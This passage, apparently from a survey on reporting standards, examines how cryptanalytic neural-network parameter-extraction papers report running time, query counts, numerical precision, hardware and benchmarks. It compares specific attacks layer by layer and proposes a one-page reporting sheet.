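Fewer sign trials may account for most of this saving. First-layer signs are slow to recover because the linear algebra involves all 784 inputs. On a 784-16x8-1 network, Foerster and colleagues spent 63 seconds on the signs of 16 first-layer neurons. If the time grows in proportion to neurons and trials, 64 neurons would take about 4 minutes with 15 trials and 56 minutes with 200. The 52-minute difference is as large as the whole reported saving. This rough estimate comes from another network and may be too high, but it shows that the time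 saving and the query saving can have different causes, since sign recovery accounts for only about 2% of the queries saved.

The 98- and 150-minute times both exclude refinement. The older refinement code didn't work on MNIST networks, and Foerster and colleagues considered it unfair to include refinement in only one attack's time. That was sensible, but an attacker who wanted the most precise weights would need longer than either time suggests. On a layer of eight neurons in a small MNIST network, refinement at first took 34.7 seconds per neuron, and their changes reduced this to 23.3 seconds. At 23.3 seconds per neuron, refining 128 neurons would add about 50 minutes. It would probably take longer, because a neuron with more incoming weights needs more critical points.

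The 98 minutes also exclude reruns and the parallel runs needed to settle undecided signs, and they apply only if the earlier layers are correct. A more exact description would be "98 minutes for one successful pass over the layers, without refinement, with a local oracle".

Liu and colleagues reuse critical points for refinement, which avoids a long search for new ones. They describe refinement as a small fraction of their total time, but it may still matter in the first layer, where each neuron needs at least as many points as there are inputs. On the 784-8x8-1 network, the first layer took 3 minutes 24 seconds when they tested signature recovery alone and 12 minutes 8 seconds in the end-to-end run. Refinement is the likely reason for the difference, since neither run had earlier layers to recover.

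### Numerical precision of the attack code

Computers usually store a weight in 64, 32 or 16 bits. These formats, called float64, float32 and float16, hold about 16, 7 and 3 significant decimal digits. Lower precision saves memory and can save time, so a paper should state which format each step of the attack used. Quoting only 32-bit results is the first item on Bailey's list of misleading ways to report performance.

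The precision of the attack's code is separate from the oracle's. Foerster and colleagues could still recover signs after rounding the recovered weights to float32 and even float16, but their target always computed in float64. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers such attacks inapplicable to its 16-bit models.

Without refinement, Foerster and colleagues recovered weights accurate to between 10^-8 and 10^-10. Refinement aims for about 10^-15. Skipping it saves a great deal of time on one layer but makes the next layer's signatures less accurate. In an MNIST network, those signatures were accurate to between 10^-6 and 10^-8 when the earlier layers were at float32 precision, and to between 10^-7 and 10^-9 when they were at float64 precision. A tenfold loss is harmless in a shallow network, but over eight layers it could stop the attack, which Foerster and colleagues call a remaining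 concern. They propose refining each layer in the background and replacing the rough weights when the better ones are ready.

The effect of precision on the speed of sign recovery is less clear. The paper's main text reports almost identical performance for float16, float32 and float64. Its appendix describes float32 as faster than float64, and float16 as slower because a safety check fails more often at low precision and the attack then has to find another critical point. Yet float16 sometimes let the attack finish when float32 got stuck on the same check. Both accounts could be true of different networks. Reporting the time and the number of failed checks for each format would make the effect easier to judge.

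Better precision can also save time. Large differences in scale between the previous layer's outputs can magnify small errors when Liu and colleagues solve for a neuron's weights, so they rescale the equations before solving them and undo the scaling afterwards. On the third layer of the 784-8x8-1 network, this made the partial weights about ten times more precise. The share of critical points that the attack could match with others rose from 88.9% to 96.2%, so it wasted fewer queries on unusable points.

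### Describing the machine

A processor's name is the least a paper should report, and it often leaves out details a reader needs. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on an Intel Core i7-14700F, which has eight fast cores and twelve slower ones, so the running time could depend considerably on how many of each they used. They also ran out of memory when they tried to use 6,000 critical points on the CIFAR-10 network, and a reader who wants to repeat that run needs to know how much memory the machine had.

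Foerster and colleagues timed the ten small networks on a laptop processor, an AMD Ryzen 7 4700U, with 16 GB of memory. They ran the larger comparison of networks and seeds on a computing cluster with Intel "icelake" processors, a name Intel has given to both laptop and server chips. The 98-minute run was probably on the cluster, since its second-layer time matches a result from there.

Combining results from the two machines would be misleading. The second layer of a random-data 100-50x2-1 network took 187 seconds on the laptop, while the larger second layer of a random-data 784-64x2-1 network took 135 seconds on the cluster. The larger layer looks easier partly because the laptop time includes refinement, which accounts for about 45% of it, and the cluster time does not. Without refinement, the smaller layer took about 103 seconds on the laptop, but the remaining difference still combines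 the effects of the machine and the network.

The abstract of *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the attack's running time for a network with 10^5 parameters as "several hours on a single core". The number of cores is useful, but "several hours" is too vague for calculating a speed-up.

Hoefler and Belli (2015), in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, propose a minimal set of reporting rules to make performance results easier to interpret and reproduce. For an extraction attack, a short description should cover:

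- the processor model and clock speed, with the number of physical cores and threads the attack used
- any graphics processor, and which steps ran on it
- the memory available and the most the attack used
- the software library and its version, the number format and the batch size
- whether the oracle ran on the same machine, and how the code called it
- the time for each step, and whether it includes loading and compiling the program

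In the port from TensorFlow to JAX, how the code called the oracle mattered far more than the change in the algorithm.

### Core-hours

A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. Core-hours measure how much computing an attack used, while wall-clock time measures how long it took. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that recovering the signs of their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network would take about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. That is about 128 core-hours if every core is busy throughout, and fewer otherwise.

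Their measured times suggest less work. In layers three to seven, the average times per neuron were 219, 295, 201, 269 and 234 seconds, which add up to 1,218. With 256 neurons in each layer, this comes to about 87 core-hours, assuming one core per neuron. Faster methods handled the other three layers in under four minutes total.

The gap between core time used and core time reserved can be much wider. In layer seven, where the slowest neuron took 684 seconds, giving each neuron its own core would reserve 49 core-hours but use only 17. An attacker who rented the whole machine would pay for all 49. Papers should therefore specify whether their core-hours count reserved time or working time.

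Papers that report core-hours need to state whether they count physical cores or threads. Canales-Martínez and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a DGX A100 server, for which NVIDIA lists two 64-core processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Unveils Nvidia DGX A100 Specs in Formal Announcement* gives the total as 128 cores and 256 threads. Each physical core runs two threads, which share its circuits, so 256 threads do less work than 256 separate cores. Counting threads as cores would make 30 minutes on the whole server appear to be 128 core-hours instead of 64.

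Software overhead inflates core-hours too. For nearly every neuron listed in layer seven, the sign test took 83 or 84 seconds after the search for critical points. If each of about 1,000 queries had the 16-millisecond overhead found on the small networks, about 16 of those seconds would be software overhead.

Cryptanalysis researchers report record computations in core-years for the same purpose, and define the unit more carefully. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) factored a 795-bit number and solved a discrete logarithm problem of the same size. They define a core-year as one year of computation on one physical core of an Intel Xeon Gold 6130 at 2.10 GHz. The factorisation took about 1,000 core-years and the discrete logarithm about 3,200.

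They also report calendar time where it differs from core time. One early step of the factorisation took 76 core-years but finished in 12 days because it ran on many clusters, equivalent to about 2,300 cores working continuously. It would be hard to judge the effort from either number alone.

Even when carefully defined, core-hours don't account for differences between machines in core speed, memory or number of cores. A core with a higher clock speed does more work in an hour, and cores with the same clock speed can differ in how much they do per cycle. An attack that needs more memory than a machine has will fail on it, however many core-hours are available. Adding cores rarely shortens a run in proportion, so a run that takes 30 minutes on 256 cores, or 128 core-hours, could take much less than 128 hours on one core, which never has to wait for another to finish.

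### Ranking the remedies

The best way to compare the running times of two attacks is to rerun the older one on the same machine as the new one. Boudot and colleagues came close to this when they compared their discrete logarithm computation with the previous record on similar hardware. Their most time-consuming step took 25% less time than the earlier team had reported, even though the new problem was larger. Because the hardware was similar, it is unlikely to explain the saving. They also ran their own factorisation and discrete logarithm computations with the same hardware and software, and found that the discrete logarithm was only about three times as hard, a much smaller gap than researchers had believed.

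A fair timing comparison requires comparable software as well as the same machine. The 844.72 and 20.47 seconds for one sign-recovery algorithm would look like a 41-fold improvement if presented as results for two algorithms. Both attacks should use the same library, number format and method of calling the oracle, and researchers should put similar effort into optimising each. Reporting the older code's time before the port also helps readers check whether the port was faithful and see how much it changed the running time.

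If the older code no longer runs or its machine is unavailable, the next best choice is to time a reference forward pass, which is one calculation of the network's output from an input. Each paper would time many passes through the same published network, once with single inputs and once in batches, using the attack's own query function. This test would have exposed the overhead of predict() immediately.

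The reference time corrects only the time an attack spends on queries. Suppose an attack takes 60 minutes on one machine, 20 on queries and 40 on linear algebra. A second machine is twice as fast at forward passes but no faster at linear algebra. The attack would take 10 + 40 = 50 minutes on the second machine, but halving the whole time would predict 30. A second reference task, such as solving a system of linear equations of a fixed size, would allow a separate correction for the rest of the attack.

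Core-hours are a weaker remedy, because they correct for the number of cores but not for how fast each core is or how well the code uses it. They are still worth reporting, because they require no extra experiments and show when an attack is quick only because it uses many machines. We would trust them to show that an attack taking 1,000 core-hours needs more computation than one taking 10, but not that one taking 15 does.

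Published times from different machines should serve only as context. On the fourth layer of the 784-16x8-1 architecture, the attack of Foerster and colleagues had not finished after 36 hours, while that of Liu and colleagues recovered 99.61% of the effective weights in 39 minutes 33 seconds, a ratio of at least 55. But switching from TensorFlow to JAX alone produced ratios from about 40 to 191, so a large gap could come entirely from the software.

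Other evidence makes a real algorithmic improvement much more likely in this case. Both signature attacks derive from the same 2020 method, and Liu and colleagues showed that its equations often had no unique solution in deeper layers. Faster hardware would not have resolved that ambiguity. The explanation for the failure and the share of weights recovered are therefore better reasons to prefer the new attack than the 55-fold difference in time.

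## Published papers checked against the list of factors

The information a reader needs to compare two extraction results fits on one page. The sheet below has twelve entries. Eleven describe the attack and its target, and one covers the older results a paper compares against, which are often its weakest numbers.

### A one-page reporting sheet

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Setting | What the oracle returns and to what precision, which inputs it accepts, and what the attacker knows in advance |
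| Steps run | Whether the run was end-to-end, every value taken from the true model, and any step left out |
| Success measure | Its definition, the input region, the tolerance, and the weights, complete neurons and signs recovered in each layer |
| Training | Dataset and preprocessing, initialisation, loss, optimiser settings, epochs and test accuracy |
| Architecture and layer | The full architecture string, the layer attacked, and how many of its neurons switch in the input region |
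| Seeds | Number of targets, extraction seeds per target, and the result of every run, including failures |
| Queries | Count for each step, whether measured or estimated, and whether it is a budget or a need |
| Software | Library and version, number format, batch size, and how the attack calls the oracle |
| Hardware | Processor, cores used, memory and any graphics processor |
| Time | Wall-clock time for each step, core-hours and any time limit |
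| Comparison figures | Whether the researchers reran the older attack and, if not, where its numbers come from |
| Released material | Links to the code, the target's weights and the raw results |

Each experiment in a paper needs its own sheet, because conditions often change between experiments. For example, Chen and colleagues used only labels to recover the first two layers of a 64-64x4-10 network and 26 neurons of the third. On a 3072-256x3-64-10 network, they used the true model's gradients to find the bends in the decision boundary, so a single "steps run" entry for the paper would be wrong for one of the two experiments.

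### Seven papers against the sheet

The next table marks seven parameter-recovery papers on six points from the sheet. "Partly stated" means that a reader has to guess something important or that two accounts conflict.

| Paper | Setting | Steps run | Success measure | Training data | Architecture and layer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | stated | stated | partly stated | partly stated | stated | stated |
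| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | not found |
| Foerster and colleagues, 2024 | stated | stated | partly stated | stated | partly stated | partly stated |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | stated | stated | stated | stated | partly stated | stated |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | partly stated |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
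| *Normal Alignment*, 2026 | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated | partly stated |

All seven papers state the setting and the steps run, though sometimes far from the main result. Foerster and colleagues report the 98-minute extraction in their abstract and explain in an appendix that they ran each layer separately, starting from correct earlier layers. They don't report testing an assembled copy against the target, so their success measure is only partly stated.

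Two papers disagree about the training data of the 2020 targets. Liu and colleagues describe the largest target as trained on MNIST, while Foerster and colleagues write that all the 2020 tests used networks trained on random data. Training data can change running time by a factor of 34, so anyone who uses the 2020 result as a baseline needs to know which account is right.

The 2023 paper did not report query counts, so readers could not see that sign recovery was no longer the bottleneck. Foerster and colleagues showed this by comparing both the queries and the time that each step needed.

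A results table can mix measurements with estimates, so comparison figures need their own entry. Chen and colleagues compared their method of sorting bends by neuron with the one in the 2024 hard-label attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues. On the first layer of the 64-64x4-10 network, they ran both methods on the same platform and measured 0.05 hours for theirs and 0.92 for the older one, a ratio of about 18. On the second layer, they measured 4.22 hours for theirs but estimated 1,479 for the older one, a ratio of 350. On the first layer of the larger network, the ratio is about 130,000, again using an estimate for the older method.

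Chen and colleagues got that last estimate, about 94 years, by timing 18,476 comparisons between bends, which took nearly 12 hours, and scaling up to the 1.3 billion comparisons needed for 100,000 bends. Carlini and colleagues had expected naive sorting to take weeks for a million bends. Ten times as many bends means roughly a hundred times as many comparisons, so at Chen and colleagues' measured rate, a million bends would take more than 9,000 years, or about 37 years if 256 cores shared the work perfectly. The two teams' estimates probably assume very different code and hardware, and the factor of 130,000 reflects this as well as the better algorithm.

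Chen and colleagues also copied running times for LeNet-5 from two other papers. The attack in one paper targeted a version with a different kind of pooling, and the attack in the other used raw outputs. Chen and colleagues label every estimated or copied figure, so readers can set these aside and rely on the measured factor of 18.

A query count and a running time in the same row can also come from different procedures. *Normal Alignment* lists about 39 minutes and 439 million queries for its new sign-recovery method on an MNIST network, and about 28 minutes and 2.35 billion queries on a CIFAR-10 network. These figures imply 187,000 queries per second on the first network and 1.4 million on the second. The CIFAR-10 count is probably an estimate of queries that were never sent, in which case the 28 minutes exclude the time needed to send them.

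Biswas and colleagues provide a good example for the "steps run" entry. They list where their code reads gradients, hidden activations or true weights, and count label requests separately. They also tested the sign search without letting it read the target's weights. Its signs became less accurate, but the finished copy still agreed with the target on most labels, so reporting label agreement alone would have hidden the drop in sign accuracy.

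They are equally careful about software. Their code searches for bends in batches, and they point out that this may not find the same bends as a one-by-one search, even with the same thresholds and step rules. The code also stores at most 2,000 bends per neuron to save memory, which can change what the attack recovers. Both choices belong on the sheet because they can affect the result.

The papers vary more in how they report seeds and training. Biswas and colleagues ran eight search seeds on their largest synthetic architecture and 40 seeded runs on the two smallest networks. Foerster and colleagues used four extraction seeds and two training seeds. In their main text, Liu and colleagues give no seeds and no training details beyond the datasets. They write that their results do not depend on how the networks were trained. The algorithm works on any ReLU network in principle, but the times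 and recovery rates they measured do depend on training.

Liu and colleagues link to a public code repository, Biswas and colleagues list their implementation and scripts, and Liu, Ma and colleagues say they have released their code and complete experimental data for convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues and *Normal Alignment* both print "XXX" where the code link should be. The June 2024 version of Foerster and colleagues' paper presents a unified codebase as a main contribution but doesn't link to it. They could build it only because two earlier teams' code was available.

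### Two attacks on the same architecture

Liu and colleagues compared their attack with that of Foerster and colleagues on 784-16x8-1 networks trained on MNIST. Both attacks used raw outputs computed with 64-bit numbers and had exact earlier layers. The table lists the factors that differed or are unknown. For Liu and colleagues, "Not found" means not found in the main text.

| | Foerster and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
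|---|---|---|
| Target | Their own network, training seed 2, 91% accuracy | Their own network, seed and accuracy not found |
| Extraction seeds | Four | Not found |
| Search region | Inputs drawn from a normal distribution | A box from −1,000 to 1,000 |
| Critical points | At least three per neuron, then a targeted search | 500 for layer 1, 3,000 for each later hidden layer |
| Recovery counted in | All weights and complete neurons | Effective weights |
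| Processor | Intel "icelake" processors on a cluster | One Intel Core i7-14700F |
| Library | JAX | Not found |
| Time limit | 36 hours | None reported |
| Layers reported | 1, 2, 4, 8 and the output layer | All |

Counting only effective weights, those that can influence the output in the search region, gives the newer attack almost no advantage on layer 4. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.61% of the effective weights in that layer, which has 256 weights in total. They must have missed one weight out of 254, 255 or 256 to get that percentage, so at most two weights are not effective. The choice matters more on layer 8, where only 12 of their network's 16 neurons switch in the search region.

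Neurons that never switch also make the 36-hour limit harder to interpret. The original signature search stops only once it has a group of critical points for every neuron, so if four neurons never switch, it may run until someone stops it. Foerster and colleagues do not report whether layer 8 of their network had such neurons. If it did, 36 hours would not be a lower bound on the time the attack needed, because the attack could not have finished properly even with more time. The attack still failed on that layer, since it had not recovered any complete neuron.

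Liu and colleagues conclude that the older attack cannot recover any hidden layer beyond the third. For this architecture, Foerster and colleagues reported failures on layers 4 and 8 and no results for layers 3, 5, 6 and 7. They succeeded on a third layer in a separate network with only three hidden layers. It is reasonable to infer that the attack would also fail on layers 5 to 7, but the inference is based on only two measured layers.

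Foerster and colleagues give the older attack's time on layer 1 as 1 × 10^4 seconds and report no variance. Liu and colleagues converted this to 2 hours 46 minutes, which makes a round number look accurate to the minute.

### How the ranking changes from layer to layer

The next table compares the older attack with the newer attack's end-to-end run. Times and query counts are for signatures, and coverage accounts for missing weights in that layer only.

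| Layer | Foerster and colleagues: recovered | Foerster and colleagues: time, queries | Liu and colleagues: effective weights, coverage | Liu and colleagues: time, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 2 h 46 min, 5.4 million | 100%, 100% | 21 min 35 s, 13.5 million |
| 2 | All | 7 min 50 s, 0.53 million | 100%, 100% | 24 min 9 s, 20.8 million |
| 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 100%, 100% | 24 min 47 s, 20.2 million |
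| 4 | 6 of 16 neurons | Stopped at 36 h | 99.61%, 98.78% | 39 min 16 s, 27.1 million |
| 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 91.63%, 88.28% | 1 h 59 min, 67.6 million |
| 6 | Not reported | Not reported | 89.57%, 87.69% | 1 h 11 min, 36.0 million |
| 7 | Not reported | Not reported | 76.39%, 28.09% | 2 h 44 min, 51.9 million |
| 8 | 0 of 16 neurons | Stopped at 36 h | Not reached | Not reached |
| Output | All | 0.01 s, 100 | Not reached | Not reached |

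On layer 1, the newer attack is about eight times faster but uses 2.5 times as many queries. On layer 2, it takes three times as long and uses about 39 times as many queries. On layer 4, it recovers almost everything in under 40 minutes, while the older attack stalled. Either attack could therefore look faster, depending on which of the first two layers is reported.

Only the older attack had exact earlier layers, but this probably explains little of the difference on layer 2. On layer 4, the newer attack took 39 minutes 33 seconds with exact earlier layers and 39 minutes 16 seconds without them. On layer 1, however, the newer attack took only 6 minutes 17 seconds in the idealised run, so its lead is either 8-fold or 26-fold, depending on which of its runs we use.

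The number of critical points better explains the 24 minutes for layer 2. Liu and colleagues collected 3,000 for every hidden layer after the first, because they use the extra points to filter out neurons from deeper layers and to refine the weights. The older attack stops collecting much sooner. The 24 minutes therefore reflect how many points they chose to collect, and fewer might have been enough for a layer this easy.

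The older attack was only 16 minutes faster on layer 2, and that lead might disappear with different seeds, since changing the seed altered the running time on this layer by up to eight hours. The gap in queries is probably more reliable. Even on the second layer of the 784-16x3-1 network, which was much harder for it, the older attack averaged 9.7 million queries, less than half as many as the newer attack used here.

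Including signs widens the gap in queries. Liu and colleagues used another 27 million queries to find the signs of layer 2, raising their total for the layer to about 48 million, or 91 times the older attack's count. The older sign test needs only about 1,200 queries for 16 neurons, but it can leave some signs undecided. The newer method keeps that test's highest-confidence answers and finds the remaining signs by solving linear equations. On the 784-8x8-1 network, the older test got 12 of 56 signs wrong and the newer method got them all right, so the two attacks' query counts are for results of different accuracy.

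Despite all these differences, we can still conclude that the newer attack can recover deep layers on which the older one fails. The best evidence comes from another experiment, on layer 4 of the 784-8x8-1 network, in which Liu and colleagues applied the original signature method to 3,000 critical points and then added their corrections one at a time. With the original method, the largest groups of matching points included wrong signatures and neurons from deeper layers. After all the corrections, every remaining group belonged to layer 4, and the only missing neuron was one that never activates. The target and the number of points stayed the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the corrections.

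The newer attack's eightfold speed-up on layer 1 doesn't show that it is faster in general, because the two measurements used different networks, processors and possibly libraries, and changing the library alone can produce a larger difference. The comparison also doesn't show that the newer attack can extract this architecture from queries alone, since its end-to-end run ended at layer 7.

Both teams could settle the open questions by running their code on the same stored networks. On layers 1 and 2, each attack should run with several budgets of critical points, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the budget. The comparison also needs results from the older attack on layers 3 and 5 to 7, using a stopping rule that allows for neurons that never switch.

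### Shared benchmarks

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared benchmark for attacks that train a substitute for a graph neural network. These networks make predictions about linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations, using the features of each item and its neighbours. The benchmark tests twelve attacks and twelve defences. Earlier studies used different datasets, budgets and measures, so their results were hard to compare.

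Zhao and colleagues used one protocol for all methods in the benchmark. They divided each of ten public graphs into separate parts for training, validation, testing and queries, and gave every attack the same query set. They fixed five query budgets, from 0.05 to 1.00 on a common scale, and varied whether the attacker had real features, real links, both or neither. Their cost figures come from a single GPU model and exclude later reruns on another.

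One paper first tested the attacks on undefended targets and the defences on their own, then ran every attack against every defended target. Several of the defences are watermarks, hidden patterns that let an owner recognise a model. The combined tests showed that watermarks can be much harder to detect in stolen copies, which the separate tests had missed. On a graph of computer products that customers buy together, four watermarks were detected 100% of the time in the protected model, but 59.2%, 14.7%, 10.0% and 0% of the time in the stolen copies.

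Even with a common protocol, a ranking can be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues used three seeds for most results. On the same graph at the largest budget, two of the best attacks reached fidelities of 83.7% and 82.1%, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 2.8 percentage points, so we cannot tell which is better. Another attack averaged 67.0% with a standard deviation of 44.8 points, so it worked well in some runs and very badly in others. The twelve attacks also overlap in their ideas, since six come from one earlier study and three are variants of a single approach that uses no real data.

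Parameter recovery does not appear to have a common test set. Papers often reuse an architecture but retrain it. For example, Chen and colleagues took the 64-64x4-10 architecture from the code of Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues and trained it on MNIST, so their target has different weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues tested their method on the models used in earlier attacks on convolutional networks, which is closer to a common test set. Each team still chooses its own budgets and measures.

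Sharing the weights is not enough either. The 3072-256x8-10 network is one of the few targets that have been reused. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their sign recovery on it and reported ten wrong signs. When Liu and colleagues ran the same method on it, they got 15. They had limited the search to a million critical points in total, instead of collecting 200 for every neuron, because some neurons would have needed too many queries. A benchmark for parameter recovery would therefore have to fix the budget as well as the target. For tests of a single step, it could also supply the critical points, so that every method starts from the same data.
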